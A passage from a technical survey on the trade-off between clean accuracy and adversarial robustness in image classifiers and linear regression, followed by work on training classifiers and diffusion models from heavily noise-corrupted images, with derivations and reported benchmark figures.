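Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and low adversarial risk. The first coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 95% and its negative otherwise. Each of the other coordinates is normal with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With 10,000 of these other coordinates and η = 0.03, a single one has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

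An adversary who can shift every coordinate by 0.06 can change the means of the weak coordinates from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. The average of the weak coordinates then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong coordinate is always 1 or −1, so this shift can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only that coordinate is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

To see that no classifier can avoid this conflict, let A be a classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong coordinate agrees with the label, and B its error rate on the rest. Its clean error is 0.95A + 0.05B. Now take an example with label +1 and strong coordinate +1. After the attack, it looks exactly like a clean example with label −1 whose strong coordinate is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get that clean example wrong, which happens with probability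 B. Applying the same argument to the other cases gives

adversarial accuracy ≤ 0.95B + 0.05A.

If the clean error is e, B is at most 20e, and the adversarial accuracy is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This bound applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution, but we can't infer from it whether photographs have such a distribution. Tsipras and colleagues found partial evidence by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them.

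### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that lowering adversarial risk need not reduce clean accuracy on photographs. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can have zero clean risk and zero adversarial risk by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a shift of length at most r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so the prediction is still correct, apart from ties.

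They then measured the smallest max-norm distance between images with different labels in four collections, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Images | Usual attack radius r | 2r | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
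| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training figure for the house numbers leaves out three of the 73,257 images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. The ImageNet subset also contained a few such images.

All the distances exceed 2r, but a sample can be separated this way even when its distribution is not. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution with 10,000 weak coordinates, for which no accurate classifier is robust. Almost certainly, any two examples with different labels will differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, which is over 30 times the required 0.12. New examples would be just as far from the sample.

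Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the data and not the underlying distribution, and that a guarantee for new images requires assuming that the data represent that distribution. Their measurements rule out one simple explanation, that these datasets contain many nearly identical images with different labels. The theorem also proves only that its classifier exists. Constructing that classifier requires knowing every possible input of each class, and a learner doesn't have that information.

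Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that adversarially trained networks did much worse under attack on new CIFAR-10 images than on the training images. Clean accuracy also fell, from 99.8% on the training images to 83.5% on new ones, whereas with ordinary training it fell by only about six points.

Adding dropout to TRADES on the Street View House Numbers dataset raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also reduced the gap in accuracy under attack between training and new images from 33 points to 8. The attack in these 2020 experiments used only ten gradient steps. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved clean accuracy by less than two points and did not improve accuracy under attack.

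### Correct examples that raise the clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding perturbed copies of training images can raise clean error, even when the copies are correctly labelled and the learner's model can represent a predictor with zero clean and adversarial risk.

A version of their example has three independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0. The label is exactly x₁ + x₃, so x₂ is irrelevant, but x₂ has variance 10 while x₁ has variance 1. The learner sees one training example, (0, 0, 1), with label 1, and chooses the shortest weight vector that fits it, which is (0, 0, 1). The prediction leaves out x₁, so the clean risk under the squared loss is 1.

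Now let an adversary add or subtract the vector (1, 1, −1). This never changes the label, because x₁ and x₃ change by opposite amounts. The perturbed copies of the training example are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 2), both with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits all three examples is (½, ½, 1). The adversary cannot change its output, so its clean and adversarial risks are equal:

¼ · (1 + 10) = 2.75.

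The learner trained only on the clean example has an adversarial risk equal to the average of (|x₁| + 1)², or about 3.60. Adding the copies therefore lowers the adversarial risk from 3.60 to 2.75 but raises the clean risk from 1 to 2.75. The true weights, (1, 0, 1), have zero clean risk and zero adversarial risk.

The copies show the learner only that the first two weights add up to 1. The shortest solution splits this sum equally, and the mistaken weight of ½ on x₂ is expensive because x₂ varies so much. In general, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the variances of the first two coordinates, and θ₁ and θ₂ their true weights, with a positive sum. Fitting the extra point (1, 1, 0) raises the clean risk exactly when

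λ₂·(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁·(3θ₁ − θ₂).

In the example, this means that the variance of x₂ must exceed three times that of x₁.

Raghunathan and colleagues also show that extra correct examples never increase the clean risk if all directions have equal variance, or if the training examples and their copies together span the whole input space, in which case the learner recovers the true weights exactly. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that the loss could disappear with enough data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had found the same pattern in a curve-fitting problem where the true function is a staircase. With few examples, ordinary training fits a nearly straight line that is accurate almost everywhere, while robust training fits local steps at the expense of the overall trend.

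### How self-training removes the penalty

Unlabelled inputs can help because they show the directions in which the data vary most. In the linear version of self-training, the learner first trains on the clean labelled examples alone. It then considers the predictors that fit these examples and whose outputs don't change under the adversary's perturbations, and chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the first predictor's.

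In the example, the weight on x₃ must be 1, and the other two weights must add up to 1. The first predictor gives both zero weight, so the learner minimises w₁² + 10·w₂², which gives w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11. Both risks fall to 1/11, below the original clean risk of 1.

This method can never raise the clean risk in the noiseless linear model. The true weights satisfy all the constraints, so the method projects the first predictor onto a flat set that contains the true weights. If we measure distance by the difference in predictions on random inputs, this projection cannot move the predictor farther from any point in the set, including the true weights. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs and a linear true function whose output the perturbations do not change.

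In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack of radius 8/255. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues to adversarial training raised its clean accuracy to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack to 58.5%. The images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. For rotations and small translations, robust training slightly improved clean accuracy even without extra images.

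### An exact trade-off in linear regression

With noisy labels, some trade-off between clean and adversarial risk remains no matter how much data the learner has. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated it exactly in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. In their model, the d input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the label is θ·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and the predictor is w·x.

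The worst Euclidean shift of length r changes w·x by r‖w‖, in whichever direction increases the error. The adversarial squared loss is therefore (|y − w·x| + r‖w‖)². The error y − w·x is normal with mean 0, and its variance is the clean risk,

R_0(w) = σ² + ‖w − θ‖².

Its mean absolute value is √(2/π)·√R_0(w), so expanding the square gives

R_r(w) = R_0(w) + 2√(2/π)·r·‖w‖·√R_0(w) + r²·‖w‖².

For any given clean risk, the adversarial risk is lowest when w is as short as possible, so the best trade-offs have w = cθ with c at most 1. Javanmard and colleagues plot the case where the noise and the true weights have equal size and r = 0.5. If we set σ and ‖θ‖ to 1, the true weights have a clean risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Shrinking them to c = 0.75 raises the clean risk to 1.06 and lowers the adversarial risk to 1.82. The adversarial risk reaches its minimum of 1.76 near c = 0.52,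 where the clean risk is 1.23. Most of the possible reduction in adversarial risk therefore comes with only a small increase in clean risk.

For small attacks, this trade-off depends on the label noise. Without noise, the true weights minimize the adversarial risk for every r up to √(2/π), or about 0.80. With noise, shrinking the weights slightly lowers the adversarial risk for any positive r.

To study learners with finite data, Javanmard and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together with a fixed ratio n/d. Varying the radius used in adversarial training traces a curve of clean and adversarial risks, which approaches the best possible curve as n/d increases. Adversarial training lowers the clean risk when there are fewer examples than parameters, and raises it when n/d is large enough.

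The penalty on long weight vectors explains both effects. With σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 1,100, ordinary least squares has an excess clean risk of about 10, because the weights fit so much of the noise. Shrinking the weights can reduce this excess substantially. With 100,000 examples, least squares has an excess of only 0.01, while the most robust predictor in the example above has an excess of 0.23. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar reversal on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy for small training sets and reduced it for large ones.

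The finding that the penalty shrinks with more data need not conflict with this, because Raghunathan and colleagues assume that some predictor has both zero clean risk and zero adversarial risk. They also describe a result by Min and colleagues in which the clean-risk penalty first grows and then vanishes as the sample increases if the adversary is weak, but persists even with unlimited data if the adversary is strong enough to change the true label.

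### More parameters and fewer underlying variables

In 2022, Hassani and Javanmard extended the exact analysis to networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, assuming that the sample size, input dimension and number of neurons grow in proportion. They found that making such a network very wide can increase its adversarial risk, even with adversarial training.

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) showed that the trade-off weakens when a few latent variables determine all the input coordinates. Suppose ten latent variables each appear in 100 identical coordinates. A classifier can average the copies without losing clean accuracy, and a Euclidean shift of length r then changes the averages by at most r/10. A classifier that reads only one copy of each variable has the same clean accuracy but none of this protection. Averaging doesn't help against a max-norm adversary, who can shift all the copies together.

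### The path of adversarial training

The exact formulas so far describe trained predictors. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks stochastic gradient descent during training. Each step uses one new example and its worst-case Euclidean shift. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and the loss depends on the input only through w·x. The step size is γ/d, so d steps count as one unit of time.

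As d grows, random fluctuations average out, and quantities such as the clean risk, the adversarial risk and ‖w‖² follow the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. For any exponent a below ½ and any fixed time T, they stay within C·d^(−a) of this solution at every moment up to T, where C doesn't depend on d. The probability that this fails shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. The theorem applies as long as the weights stay bounded and avoid points where the loss has no gradient. The same bound holds for the difference between gradient descent and a stochastic differential equation that replaces the random choice of examples with Brownian noise.

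For the squared loss and a single Gaussian class, Sabelli compares adversarial training with ordinary training under a changing ridge penalty. Let q = ‖w‖/√R_0(w). Differentiating the formula for R_r shows that an adversarial gradient step is, on average, a ridge regression step in which

- the step size is multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·r·q;
- the ridge penalty is (r² + √(2/π)·r/q) / (1 + √(2/π)·r·q).

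At r = 0.5, the penalty is 4.1 when q = 0.1 and 0.06 when q = 10. Adversarial training therefore penalises the weights heavily while the errors are large relative to the weights, and lightly once the fit is good.

The comparison process is stochastic gradient descent on clean inputs with this changing step size and penalty. Its average steps follow the same rule, but its random fluctuations are slightly smaller. Their variance contains the term (2/π)·r²‖w‖², where adversarial training has r²‖w‖². If both processes start with the same clean risk and the same ‖w‖², the limiting curves for these two quantities differ at all times up to T by a total of at most

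C·r²·(½ − 1/π) ≈ 0.18·C·r².

Halving the attack radius divides the bound by four. C depends on T, the step size and the covariance of the inputs, but again not on d. The proof also requires both quantities to stay between fixed positive limits. Since the theorem gives no value for C, it is most informative about small radii.

Sabelli also finds where training ends. Without label noise, and in the limit of small step sizes, the result depends on two thresholds for r. Below the lower threshold, training recovers the true weights, so robustness costs no clean accuracy. Between the thresholds, it converges to a ridge regression solution. Above the upper one, the weights shrink to zero. If the input directions have variances λ_j and true weights θ_j, the lower threshold is

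√(2/π) · √( Σθ_j² / Σ(θ_j²/λ_j) ).

With equal variances of 1, this equals the 0.80 from Javanmard and colleagues' formula. With two directions of equal true weight and variances of 1 and 0.01, it falls to 0.11. The ridge solution multiplies each true weight by λ_j/(λ_j + λ), where λ is the final penalty, so training shrinks the weight on the low-variance direction the most. The same happens to the weak coordinates in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, where a robust classifier cannot use information that is useful on clean inputs.

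With a constant step size, the weights may stop approaching the adversarial minimiser. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's error is zero at the minimum, so the random gradients vanish there. Under attack, the errors at the minimum are generally not zero, so the gradients keep moving the weights unless the step size shrinks.

### The remaining cost on images

Since 2020, image classifiers have come closer to combining high clean accuracy with high accuracy under attack. The 2024 CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues had a clean accuracy of about 94%, having lost far less than the networks of 2018. Its accuracy was still only 74% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a max-norm radius of 8/255.

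In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the drop in clean accuracy by treating images near the decision boundary differently. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening or removing the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable perturbation size improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust.

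Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two versions of each image by ordinary data augmentation, perturbs both adversarially and mixes them. It then penalizes the network when its output on the mixture differs from the same mixture of its outputs on the two unperturbed versions. They report that the method balances clean accuracy and robustness better than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

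The theoretical argument for the penalty closely follows earlier results on unlabelled inputs in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. In practice, methods of this kind usually replace the unlabelled inputs with altered copies of the training images. These copies aren't independent new inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement on photographs.

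## Training inputs that are mostly noise

The bounds in the previous sections grow with the size of the corruption, so they are useless when the corruption is larger than the input. For example, an image of 784 pixels, scaled so that the pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, has length 28. Replacing 80% of the pixels with independent noise of the same mean and variance produces a corruption of length about √(0.8 × 2 × 784) ≈ 35. The Lipschitz coupling bound is then below 1 only if the predictor's Lipschitz constant is below 1/35, and such a predictor hardly responds to its input.

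These bounds allow for the worst case, but random noise that is independent of the labels does much less damage because it partly cancels when a learner combines many examples. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary networks can learn from such data and derived the rule they learn.

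### Accuracy on clean test images

Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupt the training inputs in one of two ways and leave the labels correct. Under replacement noise, each pixel independently becomes a random value with probability p. Under additive noise, the whole input x becomes (1 − p)·x + p·ξ, where the coordinates of ξ are independent random numbers. In both cases 1 − p measures the surviving signal, and at p = 1 the inputs are pure noise.

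The main experiments use replacement noise on three sets of 28 × 28 images with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). The networks had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons and trained for 20 epochs on 54,210 images. For each value of p, Tahmassebpur and colleagues averaged the accuracy over 100 separately corrupted copies of the training set. The noise in each copy stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could not average over fresh noise each epoch.

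At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognise the training images. The networks still correctly classified around 80–90% of the clean test digits and 70–80% of the clothing and the characters. At p = 0.8, accuracy was about 70% or higher on all three sets. It fell towards 10%, the rate for random guessing, only as p approached 1.

### Corruption in both training and testing

In a second experiment on MNIST, the test images were noisy too. Training worked best when the training images were about as noisy as the test images. Similarly, in the thermometer example, the slope learned from noisy readings was also the best for new noisy readings.

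The reverse does not hold. Whatever the training corruption, every network did best on clean test images. If the test corruption is unknown, a compromise is to train at p ≈ 0.65, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1. (These networks received new noise each time they saw an image, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the first experiment.)

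### Expanding the kernel around pure noise

To explain the accuracy on clean images, Tahmassebpur and colleagues use the tangent-kernel regime. An infinitely wide network trained with the squared loss then gives class i the score

f_i(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y_i.

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of the N corrupted training inputs, and k(x) contains those between the clean test input x and each training input. The vector y_i has a 1 for every example in class i and a 0 for the rest. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

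In a fully connected network, the kernel depends on two inputs only through their overlap, x·x′/d, and the overlap of each with itself. Suppose the clean inputs and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 1, a training input has an overlap of about 1 with itself. Its overlap with any other input is 0 on average, with random fluctuations of size 1/√d. Apart from these fluctuations, K has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so K = r·I + s·J, where I is the identity matrix, every entry of J is 1, and r and s are constants.

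Now let a small signal 1 − p survive. The average overlap between x and the corrupted copy of training input x_j becomes (1 − p)·x·x_j/d. The overlap between two training inputs changes only by an amount of order (1 − p)², because both are corrupted. To first order, then, the class information enters only through k(x), whose entries are

k_j(x) ≈ constant + t·(1 − p)·x·x_j/d + a fluctuation of order 1/√d,

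for some constant t. (Additive noise also changes each training input's overlap with itself to first order, but by the same amount for every example, so this does not favour any class.)

Because K has such a simple form, so does its inverse. With C equally large classes, K⁻¹y_i gives each example in class i a weight of (1 − 1/C)/r and every other example a weight of −1/(C·r). It also adds a small weight that is the same for all examples and all classes, and so does not affect the choice. Multiplying by k(x) adds up the overlaps with the examples in class i and subtracts a share of the overlaps with all examples. The result is

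f_i(x) ≈ constant + B·(1 − p)·(N/C)·M_i(x) + A·√(N/(C·d))·ξ_i,

where

M_i(x) = x·(x̄_i − x̄)/d.

The vector x̄_i is the average of the clean training inputs in class i, and x̄ is the average over all classes. The constants A and B depend on the network and the noise distribution, and ξ_i is a standard normal random number.

The middle term measures how much the test input x overlaps with each clean class average (centroid), although the network was trained only on corrupted inputs. On its own, this term would make the network a centroid classifier, which chooses the class with the largest overlap. For two classes, this is essentially the classifier that Schmidt and colleagues used in their Gaussian model. The last term is a random background from the noise in the particular training set.

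### Signal against background

The signal grows faster with the sample than the background does. Each class contributes N/C examples whose signals add up, while their fluctuations have random signs and add up only to about √(N/C) times the size of one. Dividing the signal by the typical background gives

(B/A) · (1 − p) · √(N·d/C) · M_i(x).

If the surviving signal is halved, keeping the same ratio therefore requires four times as many examples. For Gaussian noise and a large sample, A and B are nearly equal. With 4,000 examples, ten classes, d = 784 and p = 0.97, the factor in front of M_i(x) is about 17, so a class overlap of 0.1 gives a signal 1.7 times the typical background. At p = 0.985, the same ratio requires 16,000 examples.

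Tahmassebpur and colleagues predict that the square of this ratio is proportional to N·d when p and C are fixed. They tested this on MNIST at p = 0.97, with 1,000 to 4,000 examples and images enlarged to up to 64 × 64 pixels. The fitted slope on logarithmic axes was 1.03, close to the predicted 1. Enlarging an image spreads the same detail over more pixels, each with its own independent noise, which makes the noise easier to average out. The benefit would disappear if neighbouring pixels had the same noise.

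### Why depth and activation do not matter

The centroid rule is the same for networks of any depth and for a wide range of activation functions. Tahmassebpur and colleagues attribute this to a symmetry. If the training inputs are pure noise, the examples differ only by chance, so exchanging two of them leaves the average kernel unchanged. A matrix with this property can have only two distinct values, one on the diagonal and one off it.

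Each layer computes its kernel from the kernel of the layer below by applying the same formula to every pair of inputs, which preserves the symmetry. When a small signal is added, each layer multiplies the change in k_j(x) by a factor that is the same for every j, because at pure noise all the training examples look alike. Depth and activation can therefore change the constants r, s and t, but not which combination of training examples distinguishes the classes.

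If the noise has the same variance as the data, t cannot be negative. With other variances, t may be negative for some activation functions, and the network then chooses the class whose average is least similar to the input.

### Tests on finite networks

In the first experiment, the network's accuracy near p = 0.9 matched that of a centroid classifier built from clean images. This match is weak evidence because the centroid classifier's accuracy does not depend on p, and the network's accuracy started above that constant level and fell to 10%, so the two had to be equal at some value of p.

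In a second, more direct set of tests of the formula, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks of width 2,048 with the squared loss on 4,000 normalised images. At p = 0.97 they fitted the strength of the signal, a constant offset and the size of the background. The formula then matched the average outputs almost exactly for every test image and class. Averaging over 100 noisy training sets removes most of the background, so this comparison tests only the signal. With the background included, the formula also reproduced the fall in accuracy between p = 0.9 and p = 1. Deeper ReLU networks gave similar results, and four activation functions gave nearly the same accuracy.

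As p fell below about 0.9, the networks' accuracy exceeded the formula's prediction by a growing margin. A linear model suggests why. With many examples, least squares multiplies the class averages by the inverse covariance matrix of the corrupted inputs. Suppose one direction contains a tenth of the total variance of the 784 clean coordinates. Under additive noise at p = 0.97, the signal's variance along this direction is 0.07 and the noise's is 0.94, so the covariance is close to that of pure noise and the centroid rule is nearly right. At p = 0.9, the two variances are 0.78 and 0.81. The covariance then also reflects the structure of the clean data, so the learner can give less weight to directions in which all classes vary a lot.

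The derivation assumes infinite width, the squared loss, a moderate sample size, and noise that is independent across coordinates and examples. The neglected terms include one of order N/d, which is about 5 in these experiments, so the expansion alone does not guarantee the close match. Tahmassebpur and colleagues argue that for large N the higher-order terms mainly rescale the signal. Simulations by Wang, Wang and Chen showed that noise that depends on the label would not cancel at all.

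Even when all the assumptions hold, the centroid rule's accuracy depends on whether the class averages differ. Suppose one class has inputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are zero, so the rule is no better than guessing, however many examples there are. The product of the two coordinates still separates the classes, but noise reduces its signal to (1 − p)², so halving 1 − p would require about 16 times as many examples.

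### Generative models trained on noisy images

Learning to generate images from noisy examples is harder than learning to classify them, because the output must be a clean image rather than a label. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step uses a denoiser, a network that takes an image X_t with noise of standard deviation σ_t and estimates E[X_0 | X_t], the average of the clean images X_0 that could have produced X_t.

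Training normally requires clean images. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, a 2024 paper, gives a way to use images X_n that already contain Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ_n. The learner adds more noise until the total standard deviation is σ_t. The added noise makes up a share

s = (σ_t² − σ_n²)/σ_t²

of the total noise variance. Both parts are Gaussian and independent, so on average the added noise also makes up a share s of the noise in any given X_t. The learner knows what it added and can train a network to predict it. Dividing that prediction by s gives an estimate of all the noise, including the part that was in the data from the start. If σ_n = 0.2 and σ_t = 0.4, then s is ¾, and a predicted added noise of 0.3 at some pixel implies a total noise of 0.4.

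The training objective builds in this correction by minimising

E‖s·h(X_t) + (1 − s)·X_t − X_n‖².

At the minimum, s·h(X_t) + (1 − s)·X_t equals E[X_n | X_t], and h(X_t) equals E[X_0 | X_t]. With unlimited data, training therefore produces the same denoiser as clean images would, for every noise level above σ_n.

Ordinary classification has no such correction because its loss does not use the noise distribution, so the attenuation bias described earlier remains. The centroid rule can still work on clean inputs, because multiplying every class score by the same factor does not change which is highest. A denoiser also always receives images at a noise level it was trained on, whereas a classifier trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones does not.

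At noise levels below σ_n, s would be negative and the method fails. Noisy images alone therefore provide no direct training for the last steps of generation, which add fine detail. One remedy is an extra loss that makes the denoiser's estimates consistent across noise levels, but it made training two to three times slower in the experiments of Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*

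### The value of a noisy image

Daras and colleagues instead add a small number of clean images. Clean images train the denoiser at all noise levels, and noisy ones only at levels above σ_n. They trained more than 80 models on CIFAR-10, on faces from CelebA-HQ and on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. These were the results in 2024 for σ_n = 0.2:

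| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 10% clean, no others | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| All noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% clean, 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

The mixture did far better than either part alone. On CIFAR-10, even 1% clean images and 99% noisy ones gave an FID of 3.53.

Daras and colleagues use such comparisons to estimate c, the number of clean images equivalent to one noisy image. On ImageNet, a mixture of 30% clean and 70% noisy images gave an FID of 1.59, better than the 1.65 from 70% clean images and no noisy ones. So 0.3 + 0.7c is at least 0.7, and c is at least 0.57. With 10% clean and 90% noisy images, the FID was 1.68, slightly worse than 1.65, so 0.1 + 0.9c is at most 0.7, and c is at most 0.67. Replacing one clean image therefore takes between 1.5 and 1.75 noisy ones. At σ_n = 0.05, it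 takes between about 1.13 and 1.17.

The paper gives a range of 1.5 to 1.75 noisy images per clean image for all three data sets, but its own CIFAR-10 results fall outside that range. Training on half the clean images alone gave an FID of 2.40, better than the 2.81 for 10% clean and 90% noisy images. By the same reasoning, c is at most 0.44, so replacing a clean image takes at least 2.25 noisy ones.

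The estimate of a noisy image's value relative to a clean one also assumes that at least 10% of the images are clean. On ImageNet, the full set of noisy images gave a worse FID than 30% of the clean images (5.32 against 4.34), so each noisy image was worth less than 0.3 of a clean one. These estimates do not apply to inputs that are mostly noise. At σ_n = 0.2 the signal has about 26 times the power of the noise, while under additive noise at p = 0.97 the noise has about 1,000 times the power of the signal.

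For heavier noise, Daras and colleagues prove a bound in a model where every example is one of k unknown points plus Gaussian noise. An example with σ times the lowest noise level counts 1/σ⁴ as much as one at the lowest level towards finding the k-dimensional subspace that contains the points, and 1/σ^(4k−2) as much towards locating them within it. With k = 3, doubling the noise reduces an example's value to 1/16 for the first task and 1/1,024 for the second. A lower bound shows that no method can avoid these exponents in the worst case. Classifiers can learn from much noisier inputs than generative models can because they have labels. If labels identified the point behind each example, the learner could average the examples for each point, and doubling the noise would reduce their value only to ¼.

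### Unknown kinds of corruption

The correction requires Gaussian noise of known size. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the method to images with blur, compression or other unknown faults. They add Gaussian noise to good and bad images until a classifier can hardly distinguish them, and train on the bad images only above that noise level. In one example with slightly blurred images, that level was a standard deviation of 1.64.

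This works best for faults that mainly affect fine detail, since Gaussian noise hides fine detail first. Masked regions require much more noise, and colour shifts are also difficult. No finite amount of noise makes the two sets of images identical, so the bad images always introduce some bias, which has to be weighed against the benefit of a larger sample. At low noise levels, a small patch of the image is enough to remove the noise, so the method can also learn texture from unrelated images whose patches look similar. The paper reports a state-of-the-art FID on ImageNet.
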